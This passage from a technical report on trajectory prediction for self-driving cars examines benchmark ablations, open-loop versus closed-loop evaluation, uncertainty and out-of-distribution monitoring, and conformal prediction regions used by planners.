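| 20% of other road users | 1.32 | 0.765 | 4.4% |
| All other road users | 1.42 | 0.803 | 5.7% |

Removing one lane segment in ten harmed both predictors' forecasts about as much as removing every other road user. This is odd for a technology meant to anticipate traffic, since a driver predicting one car's movements would expect to do much worse without seeing the others.

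Carrasco Limeros and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may rely on the lanes and the road user's own past motion, which together already reveal much about where it will go. Or the datasets may contain few real interactions, meaning scenes in which one road user's path depends strongly on what another does. In the Argoverse data, 90.7% of the manoeuvres went straight ahead.

Both readings could be true, and an average can't distinguish them. PGP's average error rose by 0.12 m when all other road users were removed. The error could have risen by 0.12 m in every scene, or by 6 m in one scene out of 50 and not at all in the rest. In the second case, the model does use information about other road users where they matter, but the benchmark contains too few such scenes for the average to show it.

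DenseTNT's diversity score improved when the model had no information about other road users, even though its forecasts became more dangerous. Its predicted paths spread out more, apparently because they no longer avoided space that other road users occupied.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo (2022) ran a more targeted version of this test, removing only road users who should make no difference. Five people watched each scene from the Waymo dataset and marked every road user who influenced the vehicle that made the recording. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one of the five, on average only 13% of those in a scene. They deleted the rest, such as cars parked far away, and had three predictors forecast the recording vehicle's path again. A sound predictor's forecast should barely change.

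On average, the error barely changed. For MultiPath++, the minADE rose 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m. But large changes in individual scenes partly cancelled out in this average, because the error fell in about 43% of them. The absolute change per scene averaged 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error, and was between 25% and 38% across all the versions Roelofs and colleagues tested. Most scenes changed little, but in a long tail of them the error changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one example, the predictor no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle went on to make.

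In the nuScenes and Argoverse results, a small rise in average error therefore doesn't show that the forecasts stayed the same. PGP's individual forecasts may have changed a lot when the other road users were removed.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. Their models may have learned coincidences, such as the number of parked cars in a distant car park, and some seem to have inferred the road's position from the vehicles on it instead of from the map. The emptied scenes were also unusual, so part of the effect may come from distribution shift rather than reliance on the wrong cues. Deleting fewer irrelevant road users had a much smaller effect, which gives this explanation some support. More training data helped, as did deleting stationary road users at random during training, which cut the average change for one model from 0.226 to 0.183 m. The most accurate model was not always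 the most stable.

Both sets of tests used models that newer ones have since outperformed, so the results may not carry over to QCNet or DeMo. Bouzidi and colleagues later provided some evidence on interactions by training several predictors on four datasets and testing them on a fifth, nuPlan. They then picked out 50 scenes in which the vehicle and another road user would have reached the same spot within 3 seconds of each other. The minADE of Wayformer, which Roelofs and colleagues had also tested, was 0.57 m on nuPlan in general and 0.87 m in these scenes. The minADE of the other full-size learned models also rose by about half.

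A crude predictor that outputs six variations of a road user's current motion did not get worse in the interactive scenes. Its error was 1.52 m there and 1.85 m in general, so Wayformer's advantage shrank from more than threefold to less than twofold. The comparison is rough because the researchers selected the two sets of scenes differently. Still, it fits the suspicion that much of learned predictors' benchmark score comes from situations where road users interact little.

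### Does a more accurate predictor make the vehicle drive better?

All of these scores are open-loop, meaning that a program compares the forecast with a recording and nothing in the scene changes as a result. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated vehicle. A bad forecast then affects the vehicle's later position, and so every forecast after it.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of test. The researchers connected eight predictors to two planners and tested each combination in 50 simulated scenarios. The predictors ranged from neural networks to a "constant velocity" model, which assumes that everybody keeps their current speed and direction. Ordinary ADE, calculated on a fixed dataset from the same simulator, did not correlate significantly with how well the vehicle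 drove. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors tended to accompany better driving, a pattern the researchers dismiss as having no realistic basis.

Tran and colleagues then measured the error again while the vehicle was driving on the forecasts. This "dynamic" error correlated strongly with driving performance. In a dataset, the vehicle moves as it did when recorded, whichever predictor is being tested. In use, a predictor that makes the vehicle hesitate at junctions will meet drivers who cut in front of it, and the recordings may contain few such drivers. Tran and colleagues call this difference the *dynamics gap*. They estimate that it accounts for 77% of the mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance with one planner and 70% with the other.

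Computation speed also affected the driving scores. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant velocity model scored 0.753 and LaneGCN, a neural network, scored 0.637. The constant velocity model needed about 1 millisecond for a forecast, while LaneGCN needed 24, which left the planner less time to plan. With the simulation slowed thirtyfold, the scores were much closer, at 0.761 and 0.742.

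These results don't mean that a vehicle should assume other road users will keep a constant velocity. The driving score weights safety, speed and comfort equally, so a predictor could score well by making the vehicle drive quickly and smoothly. Safety in this score means staying at least a metre away from others, because collisions were rare with the better planner. Eight predictors are also a small sample for a correlation.

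Bouzidi and colleagues used stronger predictors and counted collisions. They paired each predictor with a simple planner, which considers only the most probable path, and with a contingency planner, which prepares for several paths and delays its commitment until it becomes clearer which one is coming true. They also included an "oracle" that knows exactly what the other road users will do, and reduced versions of the learned models. These are some of the results from the 50 interactive scenes:

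| Predictor | Simple planner: score (collisions) | Contingency planner: score (collisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| MTR | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini, 86% smaller | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| Simple motion model | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

The small version of MTR, the Motion Transformer from earlier in the report, was less accurate on the benchmarks than the original, but the contingency planner drove better with it. Accuracy did make some difference with that planner, since the simple motion model had the lowest score. With the simple planner, the simple motion model tied with MTR.

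In the top left and bottom right of the table, a vehicle with perfect knowledge of the future and a simple planner scored about the same as one with a crude motion model and a good planner, but collided more often. So even a perfect forecast doesn't guarantee safe driving, and a predictor's score can't be treated as a score for the whole vehicle.

The differences between individual predictors are less certain. In 50 scenes, a collision rate of 2% is one collision, and 8% is four. A vehicle that drove all 50 without a collision could still have a true collision rate of nearly 6% in similar scenes, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The other road users also followed their recorded paths and never reacted to the vehicle, so the test left out the feedback that Tran and colleagues consider most important.

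In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They trained models of a single design in many sizes, with up to 118 million parameters, on data drawn from 447,000 hours of driving. minADE fell as they increased the computing power used for training. They then briefly retrained the models to plan the vehicle's own path along a given route, and those originally trained with more computing power also had fewer failures in closed-loop simulation.

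The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, while theirs changed only the scale. A developer who enlarges one family of models can probably use open-loop scores to check progress, but someone choosing between two companies' predictors has much less reason to trust those scores, because the predictors may differ in all three ways.

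The Waymo study's models planned the vehicle's path themselves, whereas Tran and Bouzidi tested predictors that feed a separate planner. The study counted a scenario as a failure if the vehicle collided or covered significantly more or less distance than the human driver had. Models that learn to imitate human driving will naturally do better on a test of resemblance to human driving. Because the study reports all failures together, it doesn't show how collisions alone changed with scale.

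Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, also read the Waymo result as holding within one family of models. They collected published scores for systems that plan the vehicle's own path, so their evidence bears on prediction only indirectly. They report a non-significant rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven systems, but the values in their table give −0.14. This doesn't establish a relationship, but seven systems are too few to rule one out.

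A better-designed open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, predicted closed-loop performance much better. It checks a planned path against recorded traffic for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, instead of measuring its distance from the path a human drove. Across eight systems, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. Of its components, progress had the highest correlation, at 0.83, while collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. Part of the reason is that the closed-loop test penalises slow driving, so a high score on it does not necessarily mean a high safety score. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems but came fifth in the closed-loop test.

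Researchers have tried similar fixes for prediction metrics. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) describes "planning-aware" metrics, which give more weight to errors that may affect the vehicle's later decisions. This would address the side-road problem if the weights reflect how serious a collision would be. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats even the better open-loop scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing them with a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

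Such a test needs a model of how people react. In Waymo's simulations, some of the other road users followed recordings and others followed models trained to imitate human drivers. A model like this is a kind of motion predictor, and it may have learned from much the same data as the predictor being tested. If neither has learned that a driver might speed straight ahead from a right-turn lane, the automated vehicle can complete every left turn safely in simulation, and the mistake will appear only on the road.

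## Can a predictor tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Benchmarks and simulations will miss some prediction errors. These errors do less harm if the software detects that a forecast is doubtful before the vehicle acts on it, because the planner can then slow the vehicle or leave more room. The forecast in the Zoox crash was overconfident and came with no such warning.

### Probability, spread and disagreement

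Most predictors already give two measures of their uncertainty, the mode probabilities and the widths of the bell curves. A predictor has to learn both from recordings, but *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out that each training scene shows only one of the futures that could have happened. If a car turned left, the recording can't show that a driver in the same position turns right 30% of the time. The predictor has to estimate that 30% from similar scenes, and if there are few of them, the estimate is not much better than a guess.

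Disagreement between models is a third sign that a forecast may be wrong. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Their forecasts should be similar where training data are plentiful, but may differ where there are too few data to constrain them. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off.

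*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble. If model *i* out of M forecasts a position with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, then:

total variance = (1/M) · Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/M) · Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average of the models' own variances and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means and represents epistemic uncertainty.

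In an invented example, five models forecast that a car will travel 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 m in the next second, each with a variance of 1 m². The average variance is 1 m². The average forecast is 12 m, so the squared differences from it are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 64 m², which average 16 m². The total variance is 1 + 16 = 17 m², and the standard deviation is about 4.1 m, compared with 1 m for each model alone. Nearly all of this variance is epistemic. The combined forecast is also centred on 12 m, a distance that none of the five models predicts, so the mean and variance are rather misleading for a planner that receives nothing else.

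Variance has another weakness when a forecast has several modes, because it grows with the distance between them. Li and colleagues compare a fork with a T-junction. At both, the only question is whether the car will go left or right, but the two paths end up much further apart at the T-junction. If the two endpoints are equally likely and lie 4 m apart at the fork and 40 m apart at the T-junction (invented numbers again), the variance is 4 m² at the fork and 400 m² at the T-junction. Li and colleagues therefore use entropy, which depends on how the probability is divided between the paths and not on the angle between the roads.

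### Do the stated probabilities match what happens?

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains how to build a reliability diagram, which engineers use to check calibration. Engineers sort forecasts into bins by stated confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot each bin's average confidence against the share of its forecasts that came true. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is an average distance from that line. For predicted positions, engineers can instead check whether the regions that should contain 80% of outcomes do contain 80% of them.

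*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, found that researchers had paid far less attention to calibration than to producing uncertainty estimates. According to the survey, current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel ones. A vehicle relying on these estimates would be too cautious in familiar scenes and not careful enough in new ones.

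Reliability diagrams are least useful for the rare events that matter most. The side-road predictor gives a probability of 0.0005 when the correct value is 0.03. On a diagram 10 cm tall, that error would put a point only 3 mm above the diagonal, and most people would call the calibration excellent.

Good calibration also doesn't show which forecasts will be wrong. If 3% of waiting cars pull out, a predictor that gives every waiting car a 3% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives the same chance to a car that has started to roll as to an empty one.

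### Does high uncertainty mark high error?

An error-retention curve tests whether a predictor's uncertainty estimates identify its bad forecasts. Engineers rank the forecasts by uncertainty, replace them with the true motion starting from the most uncertain, and plot the average error as they go. Suppose four forecasts have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 m, an average of 3 m. If the worst forecast has the highest uncertainty, replacing it reduces the average to 1 m, but if one of the best does, the average falls only to 2.75 m. A smaller area under the curve is better, and either more accurate forecasts or better uncertainty estimates can reduce it.

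In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) applied this test to 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. They trained predictors on Moscow traffic in dry weather, then tested them on more Moscow scenes in dry weather and on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow. For an ensemble of five simple networks, the average error, weighted by the confidence in each path, was 1.03 m in the familiar conditions and 1.30 m in the new ones.

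The ensemble's uncertainty tended to be higher for bad forecasts. The area under its retention curve was 0.258, compared with 0.293 for a single network. Replacing forecasts in random order would have given an area of about 0.54, half the overall average error.

However, the same uncertainty was almost useless for recognising the new conditions. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the five-network ensemble reached 52.1%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty was high everywhere and hid the difference. In a weather-forecasting task from the same project, measures of epistemic uncertainty were best at recognising new conditions, while total uncertainty was best at finding errors. An engineer therefore has to decide whether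 to look for unfamiliar scenes or likely errors, since a predictor can do well in an unfamiliar city and badly on a familiar street.

More recent work has improved the accuracy of predictions more clearly than it has improved estimates of when they are likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, October 2026) extended X-TRACK, a motorway traffic predictor that forecasts a car's acceleration and rate of turning and then calculates its path from the physics of a moving vehicle. The new version forecasts a range for each quantity and uses those ranges to calculate the uncertainty in the car's position, so that uncertainty is also consistent with the physics. Chugh and Dorn tested one version built with an ensemble and one with dropout on 2,747 samples of German motorway driving, predicting 5 seconds of movement from the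 previous 3.

| | Original X-TRACK | With dropout | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (m) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Final displacement error (m) | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Expected calibration error | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The ensemble cut the average error by about a fifth, but the correlation of 0.33 between uncertainty and error means that a linear relationship accounts for only about 11% of the variation in error. Both versions were mostly too cautious, with more outcomes falling inside their regions than the stated confidence implied. Chugh and Dorn corrected the regions afterwards with conformal prediction. An older model, cVMDx, had the best calibration error of the three uncertainty-aware models (0.10), so its uncertainty was about right on average. But that uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.05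 with the model's error, so it hardly distinguished good forecasts from bad ones.

The test scenes came from the same motorway recordings as the training scenes, so the results don't show how the uncertainty would behave somewhere new.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

When a predictor makes a forecast, its error can't be measured because the outcome isn't known yet. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) therefore measures error on movement that has already happened. The method splits a road user's recorded movement in half and trains an extra component to forecast the second half from the first, leaving the original predictor unchanged. Since the second half is known, the software can calculate the component's error at once. It then calculates the gradient, which is how strongly the component's internal values would have to change to reduce that error, and uses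 the gradient's size as a score for unfamiliarity.

On the Shifts data, this score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 51.0% for the error without the gradient. The method therefore improves on the ensembles, but it still ranks an unfamiliar scene below a familiar one 29% of the time.

The score was less stable on Argoverse. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and treated them as unfamiliar. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, but unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training on the reduced data had not worked properly. Whatever the cause, an engineer has to know in advance whether a high or a low score should trigger a warning.

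Another approach is to check forecasts against what happens moments later. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors tend to switch between low in routine traffic and high in complicated traffic. An alarm based only on the size of the error would therefore go off at every busy junction. Their follow-up, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), describes a monitor that learns the normal pattern of switching, adds up departures from it, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Under the method's assumptions, the upper limit on detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially.

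This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.93 on motorway data and 0.84 in dense city traffic, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for methods that score each moment separately. But Guo and Su created the unfamiliar scenes artificially by shifting recorded positions by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the predictors' error. Even then, a threshold that caught 95% of the altered cases also flagged 24% of the normal ones on motorways and 39% in city traffic.

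The monitor also needs time, because it examines errors in blocks of 50 (5 seconds of driving at ten measurements a second) and can't calculate a forecast's full error until the forecast period is over. That may be fast enough to detect that snow has changed how everyone drives, but it is too slow to flag a wrong forecast for one car creeping out of a driveway.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a network's internal values help predict its errors. They studied VAD, an end-to-end system that plans the vehicle's own path, and trained small models to recognise when that path would differ from the human driver's by more than 2 m on average. A model that used only the vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that used VAD's internal values. Adding the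 internal values to the first model brought no clear improvement.

The planned path helps define the error, which could explain why it helps predict it. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depended on information their simpler model lacked, such as how close the path came to other road users, and again found no clear gain from the internal values. A regulator or supplier might therefore be able to build a useful monitor without access to the network. The result is less certain to extend to forecasts of other road users, because the vehicle's own motion is unusually informative in the dataset they used.

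### Falling back on a simpler forecast

Ullrich and colleagues connected a monitor of this type to a planner. Their system compares recent forecasts from the Motion Transformer with what road users then did, and turns the error into a reliability weight *ω* between 0 and 1. The planner then calculates the danger from other traffic as:

danger = *ω* · (danger according to the learned predictor) + (1 − *ω*) · (danger according to a constant-velocity model)

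The weight moves gradually, so one bad forecast doesn't switch the predictor off. Each update adds a quarter of the old weight to three quarters of a new value, which is 1 when the measured error is zero and about 0.54 when the error is 1.

They tested the system in three simulated settings (overtaking, a junction and city traffic), with 144 runs without the monitor and 720 with it. The simulation continued after a crash, so one run could contain several. With the monitor, the average number of crashes per run fell from 1.74 to 1.06, and the share of runs without a crash rose from 36% to 51%. The vehicle made the same progress along its route, so the drop in crashes did not come from driving less.

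Half of the runs still contained a crash. That rate would be unacceptable on a road, but Ullrich and colleagues chose difficult traffic because they wanted to measure the improvement. A bigger problem is that they report no runs with the constant-velocity model alone. Other closed-loop tests have found that simple motion models can do surprisingly well, so part of the benefit may come from mixing in a second forecast, whether or not the weight tracks reliability. Changing the monitor's window from 1 time step to 30 also made no significant difference, which suggests that the timing of the weight may not be crucial.

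### When all the models agree

In the example with five forecasts, the epistemic term was above zero because one forecast differed from the rest. If all five models had forecast 10 m, the term would have been zero, even if the car then travelled 20 m. Models trained on the same data can share the same gaps. Five networks whose only training examples of towing were ordinary ones might all have predicted that the pickup in Phoenix would go where it was pointing.

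Malinin and colleagues partly answer the objection. Each network in an ensemble learns different coincidences from the data, so averaging their outputs cancels some of their individual mistakes. This reduces errors caused by chance differences in training, but it can't make up for situations missing from the data. The near-chance AUROC on Shifts is roughly what one would expect if the objection is right.

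Monitors that compare forecasts with outcomes are better at catching errors that all the models share, because they don't depend on disagreement between models. If five models are all wrong about the pickup, the error will show as soon as it moves. The constant-velocity fallback also helps because it isn't trained on the data and so doesn't share the network's gaps, although its predictions are wrong at every bend.

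### How much evidence does a small probability need?

Suppose engineers want to show that the chance of a car pulling out of the side road is below the braking threshold of 0.001, and they observe independent encounters in which the car never pulls out. If the true chance were 0.001, the probability of seeing *n* such encounters in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

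Bounding an event's chance below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without the event. Even if the true chance is 0.0005, half the threshold, 3,000 cases will include at least one event 78% of the time. If exactly one event occurs, the same bound requires about 4,700 cases in total.

The cases also have to be independent of each other and similar to the situations the bound is meant to cover. A hundred camera frames of one waiting car count as one case, and 3,000 quiet suburban driveways are poor evidence about a busy car park exit. If the engineers want separate bounds for rain, darkness and cyclists, they need about 3,000 cases of each.

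It is much easier to expose a badly overconfident forecast than to confirm a good one. Suppose a predictor gives an event a 0.0005 chance of occurring in each encounter. The chance of seeing at least one event in 99 encounters is only 5% if that forecast is right, but 95% if the true chance is 0.03. A single event in the first hundred encounters is therefore a strong reason to doubt the predictor.

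Fleets can also collect common situations quickly, as Cruise's count of more than 123,000 left turns shows. When engineers release a new predictor, they can run it on the old recordings and compare its forecasts with the recorded outcomes. Unusual situations remain difficult because even a large fleet may meet them only a few times.

Engineers can also train a model to forecast the event they care about instead of a path. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) did this for simulated systems and small camera-steered cars. One task was to predict the chance that a car would stay on its track. The paper found that over longer periods, it was easier to predict a well-calibrated chance of safety than to predict "safe" or "unsafe". The models still need enough examples of each outcome, so rare events remain a problem.

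### What a planner can do with the uncertainty

The simplest use of an ensemble is to average its probabilities. Suppose four models put the chance that the waiting car pulls out at 0.0005 and a fifth puts it at 0.1 (invented numbers). The average is 0.0204. If a collision is a thousand times worse than a delay, the threshold for braking is 0.001, so the planner brakes. With the other four estimates unchanged, it would brake whenever the fifth exceeded 0.003.

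That is sensible if the fifth model has detected a real danger, but a planner that responds to every sign of uncertainty may often stop unnecessarily. De Vita and colleagues also tested their gradient score in a driving simulator, where it separated safe episodes from crashes one second before impact with an AUROC of at least 95.8%. Half of their test episodes ended in a crash. Suppose that only one in 10,000 episodes on real roads does, and that an alarm catches 95% of these but also goes off in 5% of safe episodes. There would be more than 500 false alarms for every correct one. Ullrich and colleagues warn that an extremely cautious fallback could leave the vehicle frozen in place, which obstructs traffic and makes its behaviour hard for others to predict.

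When a prediction is uncertain, the planner can respond without stopping. It can ease off the accelerator, leave a wider gap or delay a turn until the other driver's intention is clearer. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could also ask a remote operator for help, which suits a blocked street better than a car about to pull out. Mild responses do little harm when the alarm is false, so engineers can trigger them at a lower level of uncertainty than hard braking.

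Uncertainty can also arise earlier, when the perception system classifies an object. Uber's software in Tempe changed its forecast abruptly when the object's label changed. A predictor that received probabilities, such as "60% bicycle, 40% vehicle", could change its forecast gradually.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two predictors of nearly identical design in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion, while HAICU also receives the probability that the road user belongs to each class. Both predictors fed a planner that keeps the vehicle out of regions where other vehicles are likely to be, so greater uncertainty enlarges the regions it avoids. In closed-loop simulation with 8-second forecasts, the vehicle scored 0.79 out of 1 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. It scored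 0.72 with a constant-velocity model, which is not clearly different from HAICU's score given the margins of error.

The planner drove better with HAICU's forecasts than with Trajectron++'s, even though HAICU's were less accurate. The best of HAICU's five paths missed by 5.70 m on average, against 4.71 m for Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving to better-calibrated uncertainty. HAICU did give more probability to the places where road users went, but the expected calibration error was 0.13 for both predictors, so "better calibrated" overstates the difference. HAICU had also learned from class probabilities in training, but the driving simulation didn't supply them, so the result is only indirect evidence for passing class uncertainty to a planner on the road.

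Shah and colleagues then scaled HAICU's uncertainty up and down before passing it to the planner. Shrinking the variances to a quarter raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 of the distance a human driver covered, but lowered the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. This trade-off is expected, although the margins of error on the times are wide. Multiplying the variances by five left progress almost unchanged at 0.58 and lowered the time to collision to 2.0 seconds instead of raising it. The regions to avoid may have grown so large that they ruled out safe paths as well as dangerous ones.

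## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and when does it fail?

A predictor's own uncertainty estimates come with no guarantee, so a region labelled "90%" may contain the truth only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction can correct this by using the predictor's past errors to size a region around each new forecast, so that the region contains the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can inspect, but a poor predictor gets larger regions.

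### From past errors to a region

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Engineers set aside recorded scenes that the predictor did not see in training, which they call calibration data. Suppose they want a circle that contains a car's position two seconds from now 90% of the time, so the miss rate they accept, *α*, is 0.1. They then:

1. run the predictor on *n* calibration scenes and measure its error in each, in metres;
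2. sort the errors from smallest to largest;
3. take the error with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number;
4. use that error as the radius of a circle around every new forecast.

With 99 errors, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error.

This works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the old scenes, the new forecast's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 old ones. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and so within the circle, is 90 in 100. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors was equally likely.

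The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, note that the coverage from any one set follows a beta distribution. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 errors, so an unlucky team could end up with circles that contain only 85% of future positions. With 9,999 errors, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

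Conformal prediction reaches its target coverage when the calibration and test data are alike. Chugh and Dorn applied it to their motorway forecasts with 685 calibration samples and a target of 95%, and the regions contained 95.4% of positions for the ensemble and 95.7% for the version with dropout. They divided each error by the predictor's own uncertainty before ranking it, so the regions grow as that uncertainty increases. The ensemble was more accurate, and its regions were about a fifth narrower than those of the dropout version. The calibration and test samples came from the same set of recordings, where exchangeability is most likely to hold.

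### Covering a whole path

Chugh and Dorn calibrated each moment of the forecast separately, so their 95% guarantee applies to one moment at a time. A collision can happen at any moment, so a planner needs regions that contain the other car along its whole path.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) limits the chance of a miss anywhere on the path by splitting the accepted miss rate, *α*, over the time steps. With 20 steps and *α* = 0.1, each step gets 0.005. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is 0.1.

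A 99.5% guarantee at each step needs more calibration data. With 99 errors, the required rank is ⌈100 × 0.995⌉ = 100, but there is no 100th error, so the radius becomes infinite. At least 199 errors are needed, because 200 × 0.995 = 199. Even then, the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step, so one unusual recording can determine it.

Splitting also makes the regions larger than necessary, because the sum is exact only if no path has two misses, and a forecast that is wrong after 2 seconds is usually still wrong after 2.1. Lindemann and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage in simulated scenes with three pedestrians, and the regions contained the whole path in 498 of 500 cases, or 99.6%. The larger regions leave the planner less space to use.

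Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the split by giving each path a single score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(*w*₁·R₁, *w*₂·R₂, …, *w*ₜ·Rₜ)

Here Rₜ is the error at step *t* and *w*ₜ is its weight. Engineers rank these scores as before and call the chosen one C. The radius at step *t* is C/*w*ₜ. Errors usually grow with time, so without weights the last step would nearly always determine the score, and the circle for the first step would be as large as the one for the last.

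For example, suppose the weights are 1 for the position after one second and 0.2 for the position after five (invented numbers). A path with errors of 0.3 m and 2 m has weighted errors of 0.3 and 0.4, and its score is the larger of these, 0.4. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 m after one second and 2.5 m after five.

Each path has one score, so 99 paths are again enough, but the weights need a separate set because choosing them on the same paths would break exchangeability. In a simulation with 20 steps and a target of 95%, the weighted score covered 95.6% of pedestrians' paths, while splitting covered 99.5% with much larger regions. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use the same score in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* because they consider splitting overly conservative.

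### How a planner uses the regions

Lindemann and colleagues' planner keeps the vehicle out of the regions. If the vehicle must stay at least *d* from every pedestrian, each planned position has to be at least *d* + C from each predicted position. Any pedestrian within C of their predicted position is then at least *d* from the vehicle. The researchers score each scene by its largest error among all the pedestrians, so one radius, C, covers them all.

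The planner looks for the best path that meets this condition, carries out only the first step, then replans with new forecasts. Replanning makes the car less cautious because a region that is large several seconds ahead shrinks as the car approaches it.

Lindemann and colleagues prove that the car will keep its distance for the whole drive with at least the chosen probability, as long as a permissible path exists at every step. Large prediction regions can block every path, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

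They tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 100 half-minute drives through a junction with four pedestrians. The target was to keep the required distance in 95% of drives, and the car came too close in one. This result fits the theorem, but the test departed from the theorem's conditions in several ways. The planner could breach the distance condition, with a penalty, if it found no other path. The researchers also divided the allowed 5% miss rate over 30 steps, but each drive had 60, so the total was 10% and the guarantee for a full drive was 90%.

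### An average can hide the dangerous cases

Suppose that a team checks its 90% prediction regions on 1,000 scenes (invented numbers). In 950 scenes, the other car drives straight on, and the region contains its path in 874 of them. In the other 50, the car cuts in front of the automated vehicle, and the region contains its path in 26. Overall, the regions contain 900 of the 1,000 paths, which meets the 90% guarantee. But coverage is 92% for the cars that drive straight on and 52% for the cars that cut in, so the regions miss nearly half of the cases that could cause a crash.

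This can happen because cut-ins are only 5% of the data, so straight driving mostly determines the radius. Ideally, coverage would be 90% in every scene, but *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older proof that no method can guarantee this from finite data without further assumptions. Roughly, the same scene never occurs twice, so there are no past errors for it, and engineers have to use errors from scenes they consider similar.

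The simplest way is to calibrate each type of scene separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this for 8-second forecasts on the nuPlan dataset:

| Type of scene | Coverage at 90% target | Average area (m²) | Coverage at 95% target | Average area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 | 99.0% | 529 |
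| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 | 96.5% | 390 |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 | 93.7% | 657 |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 | 95.8% | 1,313 |

Coverage is close to or above the target for every type, with lane changes falling slightly short. But the regions are large. An area of 691 m² is a circle with a radius of nearly 15 m, which would block most of a junction. Shu and colleagues, like the best-of-six scores, also count a prediction as successful if any one of its modes is close enough, so a planner would have the even harder task of avoiding the regions around all of them.

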